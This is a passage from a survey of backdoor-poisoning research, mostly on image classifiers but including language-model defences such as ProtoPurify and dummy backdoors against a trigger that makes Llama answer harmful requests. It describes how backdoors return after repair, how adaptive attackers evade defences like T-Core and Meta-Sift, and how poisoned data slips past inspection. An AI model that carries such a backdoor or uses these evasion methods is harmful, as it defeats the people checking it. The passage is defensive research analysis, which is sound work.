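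Min and colleagues trace the difference to how far each repair moves the weights from the backdoored model. Most repairs leave them close enough that a little training brings the backdoor back. Their own method moves the weights further, and the attack success rate stayed lower after retraining. If someone downloads a repaired model and adapts it to scraped data, an attacker who can write to those data may need far fewer examples to restore the backdoor than the original attack needed.

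In Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the claim is broader: a repaired model may ignore the original trigger but still respond to others. They first measure how the trigger changes the network's features:

backdoor direction = (average features of triggered pictures) − (average features of clean pictures)

They then search for a small change to each picture that both makes the model choose the target class and moves the features in this direction. On CIFAR-10, two repairs reduced the original trigger's ASR to between 7% and 21%, but the new changes still succeeded on 63% to 87% of pictures.

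These figures are harder to interpret than the retraining results because the main experiments do not run the same search on a model that never had a backdoor. The search could alter each pixel by up to 32/255 of the brightness range, four times the limit GARD used for its faint changes. Changes of that size can usually fool an ordinary network too. Before any repair, a standard search that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded on 94% to 100% of pictures. The backdoor direction also raises the target class's score, so almost any change that produces the target class is likely to point partly that way. The repaired models remained easy to fool, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the backdoor. The attacker would also have to compute a new change for every picture, which is much less convenient than using one patch on all of them.

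### Growing a trusted core

Zhang and colleagues consider a user who can trust neither the encoder nor the downstream dataset (the data for the user's own task). The user has no other data and too little computing power to retrain the whole encoder.

This user faces three possible threats and doesn't know which of them, if any, has happened. In encoder poisoning, the attacker trains the encoder, tampers with a finished one or plants pictures in its pretraining data. In dataset poisoning, the attacker plants triggered pictures in the downstream dataset without knowing which encoder the user will choose. In adaptive poisoning, one attacker supplies both the encoder and the dataset with the same trigger in each, so cleaning only one of them may leave the backdoor working.

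Zhang and colleagues found that existing defences relied on assumptions that fail in this setting. Many data-screening methods rely on poisoned pictures having unusual features. They often do when a network learns its features from the poisoned data, but a frozen encoder's features are fixed in advance, and the poisoned pictures' features resemble those of the clean ones. Even with 1,000 clean pictures, ASSET detected only 32% of the BadNets poison.

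ABL assumes that a model learns triggered pictures fastest, so it selects the pictures whose loss drops first and makes the model unlearn them. With a clean pretrained encoder, the head learned BadNets pictures at about the same pace as clean ones, and learned pictures with a faint overlay more slowly. In both attacks, none of the 392 pictures that ABL flagged as suspicious in a poisoned traffic-sign dataset was actually poisoned.

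Most repair methods need a clean set, which this user doesn't have. To see whether one would help, Zhang and colleagues supplied clean traffic-sign pictures and let the repairs change only the head. With 10% of the original dataset, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM reduced the ASR of BadNets from 95.0% to 20.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 21.9%. With 30%, I-BAU left an ASR of 21.2% and an accuracy of 16.6%. A weak training signal from the clean pictures can't explain these failures, even though the head had already trained on data from the same source, because a weak signal would have left the accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues think the backdoor and the ordinary task are too entangled in the head for these methods to separate.

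The T-Core method begins by selecting a small number of pictures that are very likely to be clean. The defender trains the head on the whole untrusted dataset and records each picture's features at three layers of the network. At each layer, the defender groups the pictures in a class by similarity, and keeps only those that belong to the largest group at all three layers. This relies on clean pictures outnumbering poisoned ones within each class. The defender then ranks the remaining pictures by how many of their 50 nearest neighbours stay the same across the layers, and takes the top 1% of the class as seeds.

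To enlarge this set, the defender trains the head simultaneously on the untrusted pictures with their given labels and on the seeds with random wrong labels. The wrong labels disrupt what the head has learned about clean pictures but affect the backdoor much less. The pictures with the highest loss are then nearly all clean, and the defender adds them to the trusted set over several rounds until the set makes up 10% of the dataset.

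The defender next uses the trusted pictures to check the encoder's channels, the small groups of weights that each detect a particular feature. The defender lowers the model's accuracy on purpose by changing its normalisation settings, then restores that accuracy on the trusted pictures by adjusting only how much each channel counts. The 10% of channels that help least are suspect, and the defender resets them.

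Finally, the defender trains the head and the reset channels on the trusted pictures and gradually adds more of the dataset to the trusted set. The defender first adds pictures with a low loss, then later switches to a test like ASD's and adds pictures whose loss falls least in a trial round of training. Training stops when the trusted set contains 90% of the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of seeds in 225 scenarios, combining five datasets, nine attacks and five poisoning rates between 10% and 30% of the target class. In 212 of them (94%), the seeds included no poisoned pictures. Errors were somewhat more common with photographs of house numbers, where stray digits at the edges make clean pictures less uniform.

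Some of these scenarios were much easier than others. At a 20% poisoning rate, the smallest dataset supplied only six seeds from the target class, and six pictures chosen at random would all be clean 26% of the time. CIFAR-10 supplied 62, and the chance that 62 random pictures would all be clean is about one in a million. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore much stronger evidence that the method works.

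The trusted set became less pure as it grew. When it held 10% of the dataset, the highest count was seven poisoned pictures, in a set of 7,325. Zhang and colleagues report contamination below 1% even at 50% of the dataset, but their counts include a case with 82 poisoned pictures out of 2,500, or 3.3%. A defender passing the set to a fragile repair method such as I-BAU would do better to stop expanding it early.

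The complete method kept the ASR below 10% against each of the three threats. Accuracy also often improved, because the reset channels could adapt to the user's task. With one poisoned encoder, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 80.8% to 90.9%. But on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.2% with an encoder poisoned in the same way.

An adaptive attack exposed a different weakness. The attacker had the encoder and the downstream dataset and knew how the defender would choose the seeds, so the attacker could run the selection in advance and design a trigger that made other pictures resemble the likely seeds of the target class at several layers.

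| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | Poisoned pictures among the seeds | ASR without a defence | ASR after T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 83.7% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 1 | 96.1% | 13.4% |
| 12 | 4 | 96.5% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 38 | 96.8% | 92.5% |

T-Core handled the faintest trigger but failed against the strongest. The result also suggests that keeping the clean set secret offers limited protection. If a defender selects the set from public data by a published rule, an attacker with the same data and encoder can largely predict it.

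### What two language-model defences assume

The users of a language model may not know, or may not want to reveal, which data it was trained on. Chen and colleagues therefore designed ProtoPurify for a service that receives a suspect model and has no clean examples of the model's task. The service does need public datasets for other tasks and a clean copy of the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned.

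The service first simulates many backdoor attacks on the base model. For each one, it calculates

backdoor vector = (weights of the backdoored model) − (weights of a model trained on the clean version of the same data)

The subtraction removes most of what the two models learned about the ordinary task. Different attacks change the weights in partly similar ways, so averaging several vectors gives a "prototype" of a backdoor. The service chooses the prototype that best matches how the suspect model differs from its base model. It then splits the changes in the later layers into separate components and shrinks the ones that align most closely with the prototype.

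An attacker who poisoned one of the public datasets might gain little, because both models in a pair would learn the backdoor and the subtraction should cancel most of it, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. The clean base model is a more serious requirement. ProtoPurify changes only what fine-tuning added to the base weights, so a backdoor already in the base model would stay there. The method suits a user who trusts the original developer but not the person who adapted the model.

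Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that ProtoPurify reduces the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. It did so in all six of their text generation tests, where the ASR was 6.0% to 9.0%. In the classification tests, the ASR was above 10% in 24 of 40 cases and reached 33.1% in the worst. Most of these attacks had started at or near 100%, so the reduction is still large, and accuracy usually stayed much higher than after plain fine-tuning.

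In another test, the attacker strengthened the backdoor's components in advance. When the attacker did not know the prototype, the average attack success rate after repair was 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on another. When the attacker had the exact prototype, the rate stayed below 10%. Knowing the prototype gave no clear advantage because strengthening the backdoor enough to survive repair also ruined the model. A 50% increase in strength reduced clean accuracy to 48.3%.

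In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do but doesn't know the trigger. Their main example is a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender implants a second, dummy backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. Different backdoors with the same purpose cause similar changes inside the model, so removing the dummy also weakens the unknown one.

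The clean data here are the correct responses to requests with the dummy trigger, along with ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals. The main tests used 200 examples to implant the dummy and 200 to remove it. A defender who received a finished model could choose the dummy trigger and write the responses afterwards, so the attacker need not have seen either. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

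| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on refusals used examples of the right behaviour but no trigger of any kind, and its effect depended heavily on the attack. The dummy trigger trained the model to refuse when something in the request pushed it to comply. Each rate comes from only 99 requests, so the 1.0% is a single success, but the differences from fine-tuning are far too large to be sampling error. GPT-4o's scores for the model's general helpfulness did not fall, but they did for one of the two other models tested this way.

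The method depends on guessing the attacker's aim correctly. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest implanting several dummies with different purposes, though this requires more computation and might make the model less useful. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker would not know the dummy trigger, but could try to build a backdoor that works through different internal changes and so might survive the dummy's removal.

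## Can a defender find clean data in an untrusted dataset?

Finding a clean set in an untrusted dataset is easier than removing all the poison, because the defender needs only a few hundred or a few thousand pictures and can reject any that look doubtful. But the pictures it keeps have to be almost perfectly clean, since eight poisoned ones in 1,000 were enough to disable I-BAU.

### Checking pictures by hand

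Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can find clean data in a poisoned dataset. They hired 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 10% poison from a different attack. Each annotator checked one dataset, and each dataset had three annotators. The annotators saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

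The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates and allows for the 9.13% of clean pictures that the annotators wrongly rejected.

| What the attack changes | Attacks | Poison missed | Poison in the pictures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Picture and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Picture only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

Inspection works fairly well against dirty-label attacks, but it still leaves more poison than I-BAU can tolerate. It hardly helps against attacks that change only the picture. The professionals missed over 86% of the poison, while someone who rejected 9.13% of the pictures at random would miss about 91%.

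A defender could ask three people to check every picture and keep only those that all three pass. If their mistakes were independent, the share of dirty-label backdoor pictures that got through would fall from 10.8% to about 0.13%, but the defender would also lose a quarter of the clean pictures. For attacks that change only the picture, about 64% of the poisoned pictures would still get through. These figures are optimistic because real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A picture that fools one person will often fool the next.

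The study used only CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny, and people might do better or worse with large photographs. Large datasets also take a long time to check. Schneider and colleagues calculate that checking 1% of ImageNet-6k, a larger version of ImageNet, would mean looking at more than 78,000 pictures. At five seconds each, that would take one person about 108 hours.

### Why outlier scores fail

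An automatic alternative is to give each picture a score for how unusual it is and keep the least unusual ones in each class. Zeng and colleagues tried five such scores on CIFAR-10:

- **Class average:** the distance between the picture's pixels and the average picture of its class.
- **Reconstructed average:** the same distance, measured from a typical picture of the class that the defender reconstructs from a model trained on the poisoned data.
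- **Spectral:** how far the picture's features lie along the main direction in which its class varies.
- **Early loss:** how quickly a model learns the picture, on the assumption that it learns poison fastest.
- **Self-influence:** how much the picture affects the training loss of the finished model.

Each score was used to select 100 pictures per class. The table shows how many of the 100 pictures from the target class were clean. The label-flipping attack labels pictures of cats as dogs, and Poison Frogs makes a model misclassify one specific picture without a trigger.

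| Attack | Random choice | Class average | Reconstructed average | Spectral | Early loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 83.3 | 92 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Narcissus | 90 | 90 | 0 | 94 | 82 | 88.3 |
| Poison Frogs | 90 | 90 | 72.7 | 87 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| BadNets | 66.7 | 63 | 62 | 76 | 67 | 70.3 |

Every score did worse than random selection against at least one attack. The best result against BadNets left 24 poisoned images in a supposedly clean set of 1,000, three times the number that disabled I-BAU.

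A score fails worst when an attack reverses the assumption behind it. A model learns mislabelled pictures slowly, so the early-loss score ranks them as the safest. When 20% of labels were randomly wrong, about 90% of the pictures it selected had wrong labels. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 pictures nearest the reconstructed average were poisoned. The poisoned model had probably learned the trigger as the strongest sign of the target class, so the average picture reconstructed from it would resemble the trigger.

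### How Meta-Sift works

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose instead, looks for a way to divide the data so that one part is a poor guide to the other. Suppose the defender splits the dataset into a part to keep, K, and a part to exclude, E. The ideal split would

maximise the total loss on E of a model trained only on K

If all the patched cats labelled "aeroplane" are in E, a model trained on K will classify them as cats, and the loss on E will be high. If the patched cats are in K and E contains ordinary pictures, the model will label most of E correctly, and the loss will be low. The method also requires K to contain the same number of pictures from each class and at least half of the dataset, because it assumes that most of the data are clean.

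The reasoning is less obvious for clean-label attacks, because a model trained on clean images of aeroplanes may well recognise an aeroplane with a faint trigger. Meta-Sift therefore has to rely on the trigger changing the image enough to raise the loss.

Nobody could try every split, since 50,000 pictures can be divided in 2⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the choice between K and E with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each picture:

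choose the weights to maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) × lossᵢ, for a model trained to minimise Σ vᵢ × lossᵢ

A picture with a weight near 1 counts mainly towards training, and one with a weight near 0 counts mainly towards the test. Weights between 0 and 1 let the defender improve the split in small steps, as in ordinary training.

Adjusting 50,000 separate weights would still be slow, so Meta-Sift uses a small network of about 100 nodes that takes a picture's loss and returns the picture's weight. MW-Net uses a similar network but adjusts it to lower the loss on a clean set. Meta-Sift needs no clean set because it instead uses the loss on the pictures it has given low weights.

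The defender trains the main model once on all the data with every weight set to 1, then makes a second pass in small batches. For each batch, the defender makes a trial update of the model, uses the result to adjust the weighting network, and then updates the model properly with the new weights. Training stops after this second pass, while most weights are still high. The trained model and its weighting network form a "sifter".

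A single sifter's results depend too much on chance, so the defender trains five with different random seeds. Each assigns weights to the pictures in a copy of the dataset that has been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. A clean picture should keep a high weight despite these changes, while a poisoned one is more likely to lose it. The defender averages each picture's five weights and keeps the pictures with the highest averages in each class.

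Using several sifters and randomly altering the pictures both help a defender find clean data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poison, one sifter could select 1,550 pictures before the first poisoned one appeared, five could select 5,170, and ten only slightly more. Without the random alterations, the limit was 280. It was 1,780 with horizontal flips alone but 150 with vertical flips alone, perhaps because upside-down objects, such as trucks, look odd with or without a trigger.

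### How clean the selected pictures are

In the main tests, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, traffic signs, photographs of celebrities and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They tried up to 12 attacks on each dataset, nine of them backdoors, and ran each test three times. None of the selected sets contained any poison.

The result held on CIFAR-10 at lower poisoning rates and at a higher rate of 40%. The tests at the lowest rates are weaker evidence because, when 1% of the target class is poisoned, 100 pictures chosen from it at random will all be clean 37% of the time. At 40%, chance could not explain the result.

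Defences also worked well with the selected pictures. On traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the ASR of five attacks to between 4.5% and 10.7%, compared with 5% to 19% when it used randomly chosen pictures that were all clean. Zeng and colleagues suggest that pictures which keep their high weights through cropping and blurring are more typical of their class, which makes triggers easier to reconstruct. Consistent with this, triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from the selected pictures fooled the model slightly more reliably.

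For ordinary fine-tuning, typical pictures could be a disadvantage, because Meta-Sift favours those with a low loss, and these barely change the weights.

The selected set also has to stay small. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean pictures (10% of the dataset) when the attack flipped labels, but against Narcissus its precision dropped beyond about 2,000 (5%). Sets of this size are enough for I-BAU or Neural Cleanse, but not for training a good model from scratch.

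The limit is clearer on ImageNet, where Zeng and colleagues sifted ten classes at a time because sifting the full dataset would have taken too much computation. At the speed they report, repeating this for all 1,000 classes would yield 100,000 pictures in about 17 hours. GARD needs only 20,000, but a single poisoned picture raised its ASR to 19%, so all 100 selections would have to be free of poison. Removing the universal backdoor by fine-tuning took about 512,000 pictures, far more than Meta-Sift could supply.

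### When most of a class is poisoned

Meta-Sift fails when clean pictures are not the majority. When half of the target class was poisoned (or half of all pictures, for attacks on every class), 12% to 32% of the pictures it selected from the affected classes were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues consider this attack impractical because controlling half of CLIP's training data would mean altering 200 million captioned pictures.

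But the assumption applies to each class separately, and half of one class can be a small part of a dataset. An attacker who relabelled 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as aeroplanes would change 10% of the data and supply half the pictures with that label. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so relabelling another 1,280 would have the same effect and change only 0.1% of the data. The defender might notice that one class had doubled in size, but this is harder to notice in a web dataset whose classes already vary in size.

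The universal backdoor, by contrast, spreads its 2,000 poisoned pictures over 1,000 classes, about two per class, so clean pictures remain an overwhelming majority in each.

### Attackers who know about Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the entire training set and knew exactly how Meta-Sift worked. The attacker tried two ways of disguising poisoned pictures with faint noise.

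In one attack, the attacker trained a model on the clean part of the data and adjusted the noise until that model fitted the poisoned pictures. This reduced the average loss on those pictures from 5.135 to 0.0015. In the other attack, the attacker trained five sifters and adjusted the noise to raise the weights they gave the poisoned pictures. When the attacker ran the same sifters again, they selected only poisoned pictures for the target class.

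The defender then trained new sifters on the altered dataset. In all six tests, the 1,000 pictures they selected were clean. However, the noise had also damaged some of the attacks, as these attack success rates show:

| Attack | Without noise | Noise to suit a clean model | Noise to suit the old sifters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 27.6% | 6.4% | 45.7% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
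| BadNets | 95.8% | 88.9% | 91.6% |

The BadNets results are the most informative because the backdoor still worked. With Narcissus, the noise had already ruined the attack, so it matters much less that Meta-Sift left those pictures out.

Neither attack goes far enough to show whether a defender can find clean data in an untrusted dataset. The attacker fitted the noise to models trained before the data was altered, but the defender trained new sifters on the altered pictures. A more determined attacker could train new sifters on the altered data, adjust the noise and repeat, much as one attacker in the GARD tests repeatedly simulated the repair. The attacker would not need to fill the clean set with poison, since one poisoned picture among 100 disabled the frequency detector.

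Zeng and colleagues argue that attacking Meta-Sift is hard because the attacker has to predict how each change will affect the whole training process, and because poisoned pictures have to outrank nearly all the clean ones to enter the small set it selects. They leave open whether a successful attack exists. No later attack designed to defeat Meta-Sift seems to have been published, which may only mean that few people have tried. Ordinary attacks have sometimes got poisoned pictures into its selection, as in Zhang and colleagues' transfer-learning tests.

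### Using known poison as well as clean pictures

Meta-Sift uses no verified pictures, whereas SAGE starts from 20 clean ones and two known to be poisoned. Han and colleagues argue that someone who inspects data carefully enough to certify clean pictures will also find some poisoned ones, and that these are more informative about the attack. A defender can use a confirmed poisoned picture to look for others like it, while a clean set only shows what is normal.

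A set of 22 pictures is too small to train a classifier, so SAGE learns how to measure similarity from another dataset, CIFAR-100. In each training step, the defender hides the labels of some pictures and predicts them from the labels of the others, giving more weight to those with similar features. The network gradually learns features that bring pictures of the same class together. The defender then applies the same rule to the suspect dataset without further training:

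poison score = (total weight of the poisoned references) ÷ (total weight of all references)

A reference's weight rises steeply with its similarity to the picture being tested. The defender discards any picture that scores 0.5 or more. With two poisoned references and 20 clean ones, a picture reaches that score when the poisoned references have, on average, ten times the weight of the clean ones. Training the network takes about 30 minutes, and screening 50,000 pictures takes four minutes.

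Wicked Oddities is a backdoor attack that picks the most effective pictures in the target class to poison. Against three versions of it, SAGE kept clean accuracy at 94% or above but left attack success rates of 27%, 34% and 46%. Another detector, FLARE, cut the success rates to between 7% and 10%, but discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures in an attack without a trigger. The attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, so this attack seems to need most of its poisoned pictures to work.

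Han and colleagues found that SAGE detected far more poison than Meta-Sift, but they used Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked pictures rather than to select the best ones. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that using Meta-Sift to find poison requires knowing the poisoning rate or guessing a cut-off. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well Meta-Sift chooses a clean set.

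### What verification costs

SAGE uses only 22 references, but finding the two poisoned ones may mean checking many more pictures. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the training data was poisoned, so an expert who never made a mistake would have to examine about 200 random pictures to find two poisoned ones. The annotators in the human study caught only about 14% of the poison when an attack changed only the picture. At that rate, they would need to examine about 1,430 pictures and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones.

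Han and colleagues therefore assume careful forensic work on each picture. SAGE seems best suited to a defender who has already discovered an attack and recovered a few of the poisoned files.

Poisoned pictures among the "clean" references could also do harm. Han and colleagues did not test this, but the formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. Suppose one of the 20 "clean" references is poisoned and resembles the other poisoned pictures as closely as the two known ones do. A poisoned reference must then have 19 times the weight of a clean one, instead of ten times, for the score to reach 0.5. With two such mistakes, the score can never reach 0.5, because there are as many poisoned pictures among the "clean" references as among the known poisoned ones.

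Both mistakes could occur in the target class, which supplies two of the clean references. If 10% of that class is poisoned and the checking is only as good as the annotators', the chance is about 18% that at least one of the two is poisoned and about 1% that both are.

SAGE also assumes that the attacker does not know which pictures the expert will verify, since the expert chooses them after the poisoning. Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who does know, and they did not test any adaptive attack. They think a more basic weakness is that the poisoned pictures might not resemble one another. Even without knowing the verified set, an attacker could vary the poisoned pictures so that two known examples would be little help in finding the rest, though each picture might then contribute less to the attack.

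### Collecting a separate private set

A defender can avoid searching the untrusted dataset for clean data by taking new photographs or getting data from an unrelated source. The attacker then can't alter the clean data, but may still be able to read it unless the defender keeps it secret.

Getting the clean set from a different source probably matters more than keeping it secret, because poison in the clean set does proven harm, while no one has yet measured the effect of an attacker merely seeing the set. But keeping it secret takes little effort once the defender has collected the pictures. New photographs also have the advantage that the suspect model has not trained on them.

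The number of clean pictures needed depends on the defence. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares each training picture with clean ones from the same class. It uses 30 clean pictures per class, and detection got worse with very few. With 30, it found more than 99.5% of the poison on average on each of three datasets and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean pictures.

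Thirty pictures per class means 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and would mean 30,000 for the full ImageNet. A defender could photograph ten kinds of object 30 times each in an afternoon, but doing the same for 1,000 kinds, including rare animals, would be a large project. Some repair methods save labour by using unlabelled pictures. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), for example, uses sets of 5,000.

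Defenders can't always collect clean data privately. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* gives the example of video from the public, where defenders would have to supervise the filming and uploading to guarantee clean data. It also notes that some companies may be unwilling to collect clean data for the firms that build their models.

### When private pictures differ from the training data

New pictures may differ from the training data in camera, background or mix of classes, and these differences can cause false alarms. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a detector that looks for classes a model predicts unusually often. An unbalanced validation set can produce the same pattern without any backdoor, so the defender has to control the set's mix of classes.

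SCR might have a similar problem. It approximates the features of each training picture with a mixture of the clean pictures' features, then checks for a difference that many pictures in one class share. If the clean pictures came from another camera, every training picture would show a shared difference. SCR compares classes, so a difference that affected them all equally might cancel out, but one that mainly affected night-time photographs of foxes could make the fox class look poisoned.

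The loss can be small, however. *REFINE* (2025) defends a model by training a network to transform its inputs. The paper tests this defence on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. The ASR fell from 100% to 1.40%, and accuracy fell from 91.18% to 88.39%. With pictures that matched the training data, the ASR fell to 1.05% and accuracy to 90.50%. The mismatch therefore lowered accuracy by about two points and barely weakened the protection. But CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 pictures with shrunken ones from ImageNet, so this is a mild test of how well the defence would work with a defender's own photographs.

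In a harsher test, *ArcGen* (2025) trained a detector of backdoored models on ten ImageNet classes that the suspect models had never seen. Its AUC was up to 14% higher than MNTD's under the same conditions. This shows that some detectors work better than others on unfamiliar classes, but it doesn't show how much better either would have done with matching data. Wei and colleagues found that several repairs worked much less well with outside data, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the REFINE result.

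Abad and colleagues recommend that the defender use new examples from the same distribution as the training data. For traffic signs, that might mean photographing the same types of sign with a similar camera and cropping the photos in the same way, which copies the format of the training data without using any of the attacker's files.

| Source of the clean set | Main risk of poison | What the attacker may know | Match with the training data |
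|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by hand | Faint, clean-label triggers | The pool, but not the choice | Close |
| Meta-Sift | Poison in the majority of a class, or a better adaptive attack | The pool and the method | Close, but favours typical pictures |
| SAGE's verified set | Mistakes by the expert | The pool, but not the choice | Close |
| Private collection | Low if the source is independent | Little, if it stays secret | Varies |

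A defender could also combine these approaches by using a small private set to start selecting more pictures from the untrusted data. T-Core already enlarges a trusted core, but it takes the first pictures from the untrusted dataset, where an attacker can predict them. Starting with private pictures would remove that weakness, and the larger set would still resemble the training data. An attacker could still try to get poisoned pictures selected as the set grew, and the private pictures would have to match the dataset well enough to guide the selection.

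## Do defences that need no clean set do better?

If a defence needs no clean set, the attacker has none to poison or study. But the defender must then rely on the training data alone, and the attacker may have supplied some or all of it. In published comparisons, older defences of this kind mostly do slightly worse than clean-set defences. Some newer ones do much better, though mainly in tests run by their designers.

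### Why every defence has to assume something

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature using the dataset alone. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture of something else contained a hat. The hats work as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible picture with a correct label, so a defender who has only the dataset can't tell whether an attacker added the hats or the cats were wearing them when photographed.

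An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model label an image "deer".

A clean set can settle some of these cases. If hats are common on cats in the training data but rare in the defender's own photographs, the hats are suspicious. It wouldn't help with the tennis ball, which looks just as normal in both. A defender without a clean set has to replace this evidence with an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in existing defences, and each can fail:

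| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a model's features | The attacker designs the trigger to make the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The trigger has another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | A clean-label attack uses examples that do help |
| Common features are enough to train an accurate model | Accuracy also depends on features that few examples contain |

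Clean-set defences make such assumptions too. Neural Cleanse, for instance, assumes that the trigger is small. Under the fourth assumption, a defender can prove that no attack below a certain size can succeed, but for real datasets the proof covers only a small number of poisoned examples if the model must stay accurate.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

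strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is how clearly a model favours the given label for an example with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that contain it. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. To measure the strength of a trigger, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their defence uses a cheaper approximation to find the examples that contain the strongest feature, and removes them.

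They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself be a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's pattern first. This argument is consistent, but the user's model would still have the weaker backdoor. Every dataset also has a strongest feature, so a defender who applies the method to clean data would presumably discard useful examples.

Pan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in the ASSET paper. They use a standard result about telling two sources of data apart:

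lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between the clean and poisoned sources is 1 when they never produce the same example. If pictures with the trigger added never occur naturally, TV is 1 and a detector that makes no mistakes must exist. This condition can fail when the trigger is an ordinary object such as a hat, since a realistic picture of a cat in a hat could occur naturally. Even when the condition holds, the result doesn't show how to find the detector.

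### What replaces the clean set

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume separate groups. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and records the features of every picture. A patched cat labelled "aeroplane" gets that label because of the patch, while a real aeroplane gets it because of its wings, so their features should differ. For spectral signatures, the defender finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most and gives each picture in that class a score:

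score = ((features − class average) · v)²

The defender then removes the pictures with the highest scores. In activation clustering, the defender splits each class's features into two groups and discards the one that looks poisoned, usually the smaller.

*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* compares spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10. Against BadNets, both reduced the ASR from 98.4% to 3.2%. Against a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture, the ASR was 97.4% with spectral signatures and 100% with activation clustering. According to the paper, a patched picture keeps most of the features of its original class, whereas a network can learn to give pictures with a global pattern almost the same features as real members of the target class. Both methods failed against the global pattern even though they were given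 information a real defender would not have: the target class and, for spectral signatures, the number of poisoned pictures.

ABL relies on triggered pictures being the fastest to learn, while DBD relies on their labels being wrong. In DBD, the defender first trains the feature extractor on pictures without their labels, so that it can't link a trigger to a class. The defender then adds the labels, trains a classifier, and discards the labels to which it gives a low probability.

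Xu and colleagues tested both methods, and the results follow these assumptions closely. The clean-image attacks in the table change only the labels of training pictures, not the pictures themselves. The figures are attack success rates after the defence:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ABL | DBD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Three clean-label attacks | 0.4% to 5.2% | 57.8% to 98.3% |
| Two clean-image attacks | 99.6% to 100% | 1.6% to 6.9% |

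DBD fails when the labels are correct, because it then has no wrong labels to detect. ABL fails when the attacker adds nothing to the pictures, probably because the model then has no easy pattern to learn first. Either method would look excellent in a paper that tested it only against attacks it can stop.

Other methods, such as MeCa and D-BR, rely on how images respond when the defender perturbs them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, D-BR reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 1.5%, but left it at 98.3% for one clean-label attack and 100% for one clean-image attack.

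The self-supervised cleansing method also learns features without labels, but then checks each picture's label against those of its neighbours. The defender trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops. A patched cat picture should then have features close to those of other cat pictures, since the patch is a small part of the picture. On CIFAR-10, the defender finds each picture's 2,500 nearest neighbours and keeps the picture only if its label is the most common one among them.

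This filter removed 968 of the 1,000 BadNets pictures and kept 89% of the clean ones, but the 32 poisoned pictures that got through were enough for an ASR of 68.9%. The defender therefore puts some of the rejected pictures back with new labels. If a rejected picture's neighbours agree strongly enough on a label, the picture gets that label, so a patched cat labelled "aeroplane" is relabelled "cat". Training on such pictures teaches the model to ignore the patch, and the ASR fell to 4.2%. With relabelling but no filter, the ASR was 79.8%.

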